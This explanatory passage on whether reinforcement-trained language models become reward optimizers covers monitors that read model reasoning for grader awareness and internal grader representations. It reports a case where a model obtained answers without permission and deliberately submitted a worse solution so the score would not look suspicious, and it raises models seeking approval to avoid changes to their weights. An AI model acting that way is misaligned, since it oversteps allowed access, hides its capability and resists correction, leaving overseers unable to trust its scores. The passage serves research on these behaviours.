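A model can think about its grader without being guided by it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) separates the two in an experiment where a user claims to be one of the model's graders. A second model reads the first model's reasoning and records separately whether it mentions the grader, gives the grader's wishes as a reason to answer, or suspects a test. Mentioning the grader shows only that the model is aware of it, while giving the grader's wishes as a reason is evidence of motive. Even so, written reasoning doesn't always match what drives a model's behaviour.

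Researchers can also look inside the network. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader. When researchers suppressed this representation, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had helped the model earn reward. Nobody has shown the same for the Atari agents.

A model that knows about a reward and can get it may still give up points on purpose. In another case that Højmark and colleagues take from Anthropic's reports, a version of Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anyone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model lacked the answers or didn't care about the result.

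These results do not yet meet Turner's conditions for accepting that ordinary reinforcement learning has produced a reward optimizer. Across varied tasks, the system would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time when it could not have both. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 versions did what they believed the grader would reward, but the experiments did not show them trying to change how the grader assigned rewards.

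Højmark and colleagues' measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding further changes to its weights. Researchers could test for this difference by convincing a model that a grader will still score its work but can no longer affect the model itself. A model that values approval for its own sake should keep trying to please that grader, while one that was only protecting another aim would have no reason to.
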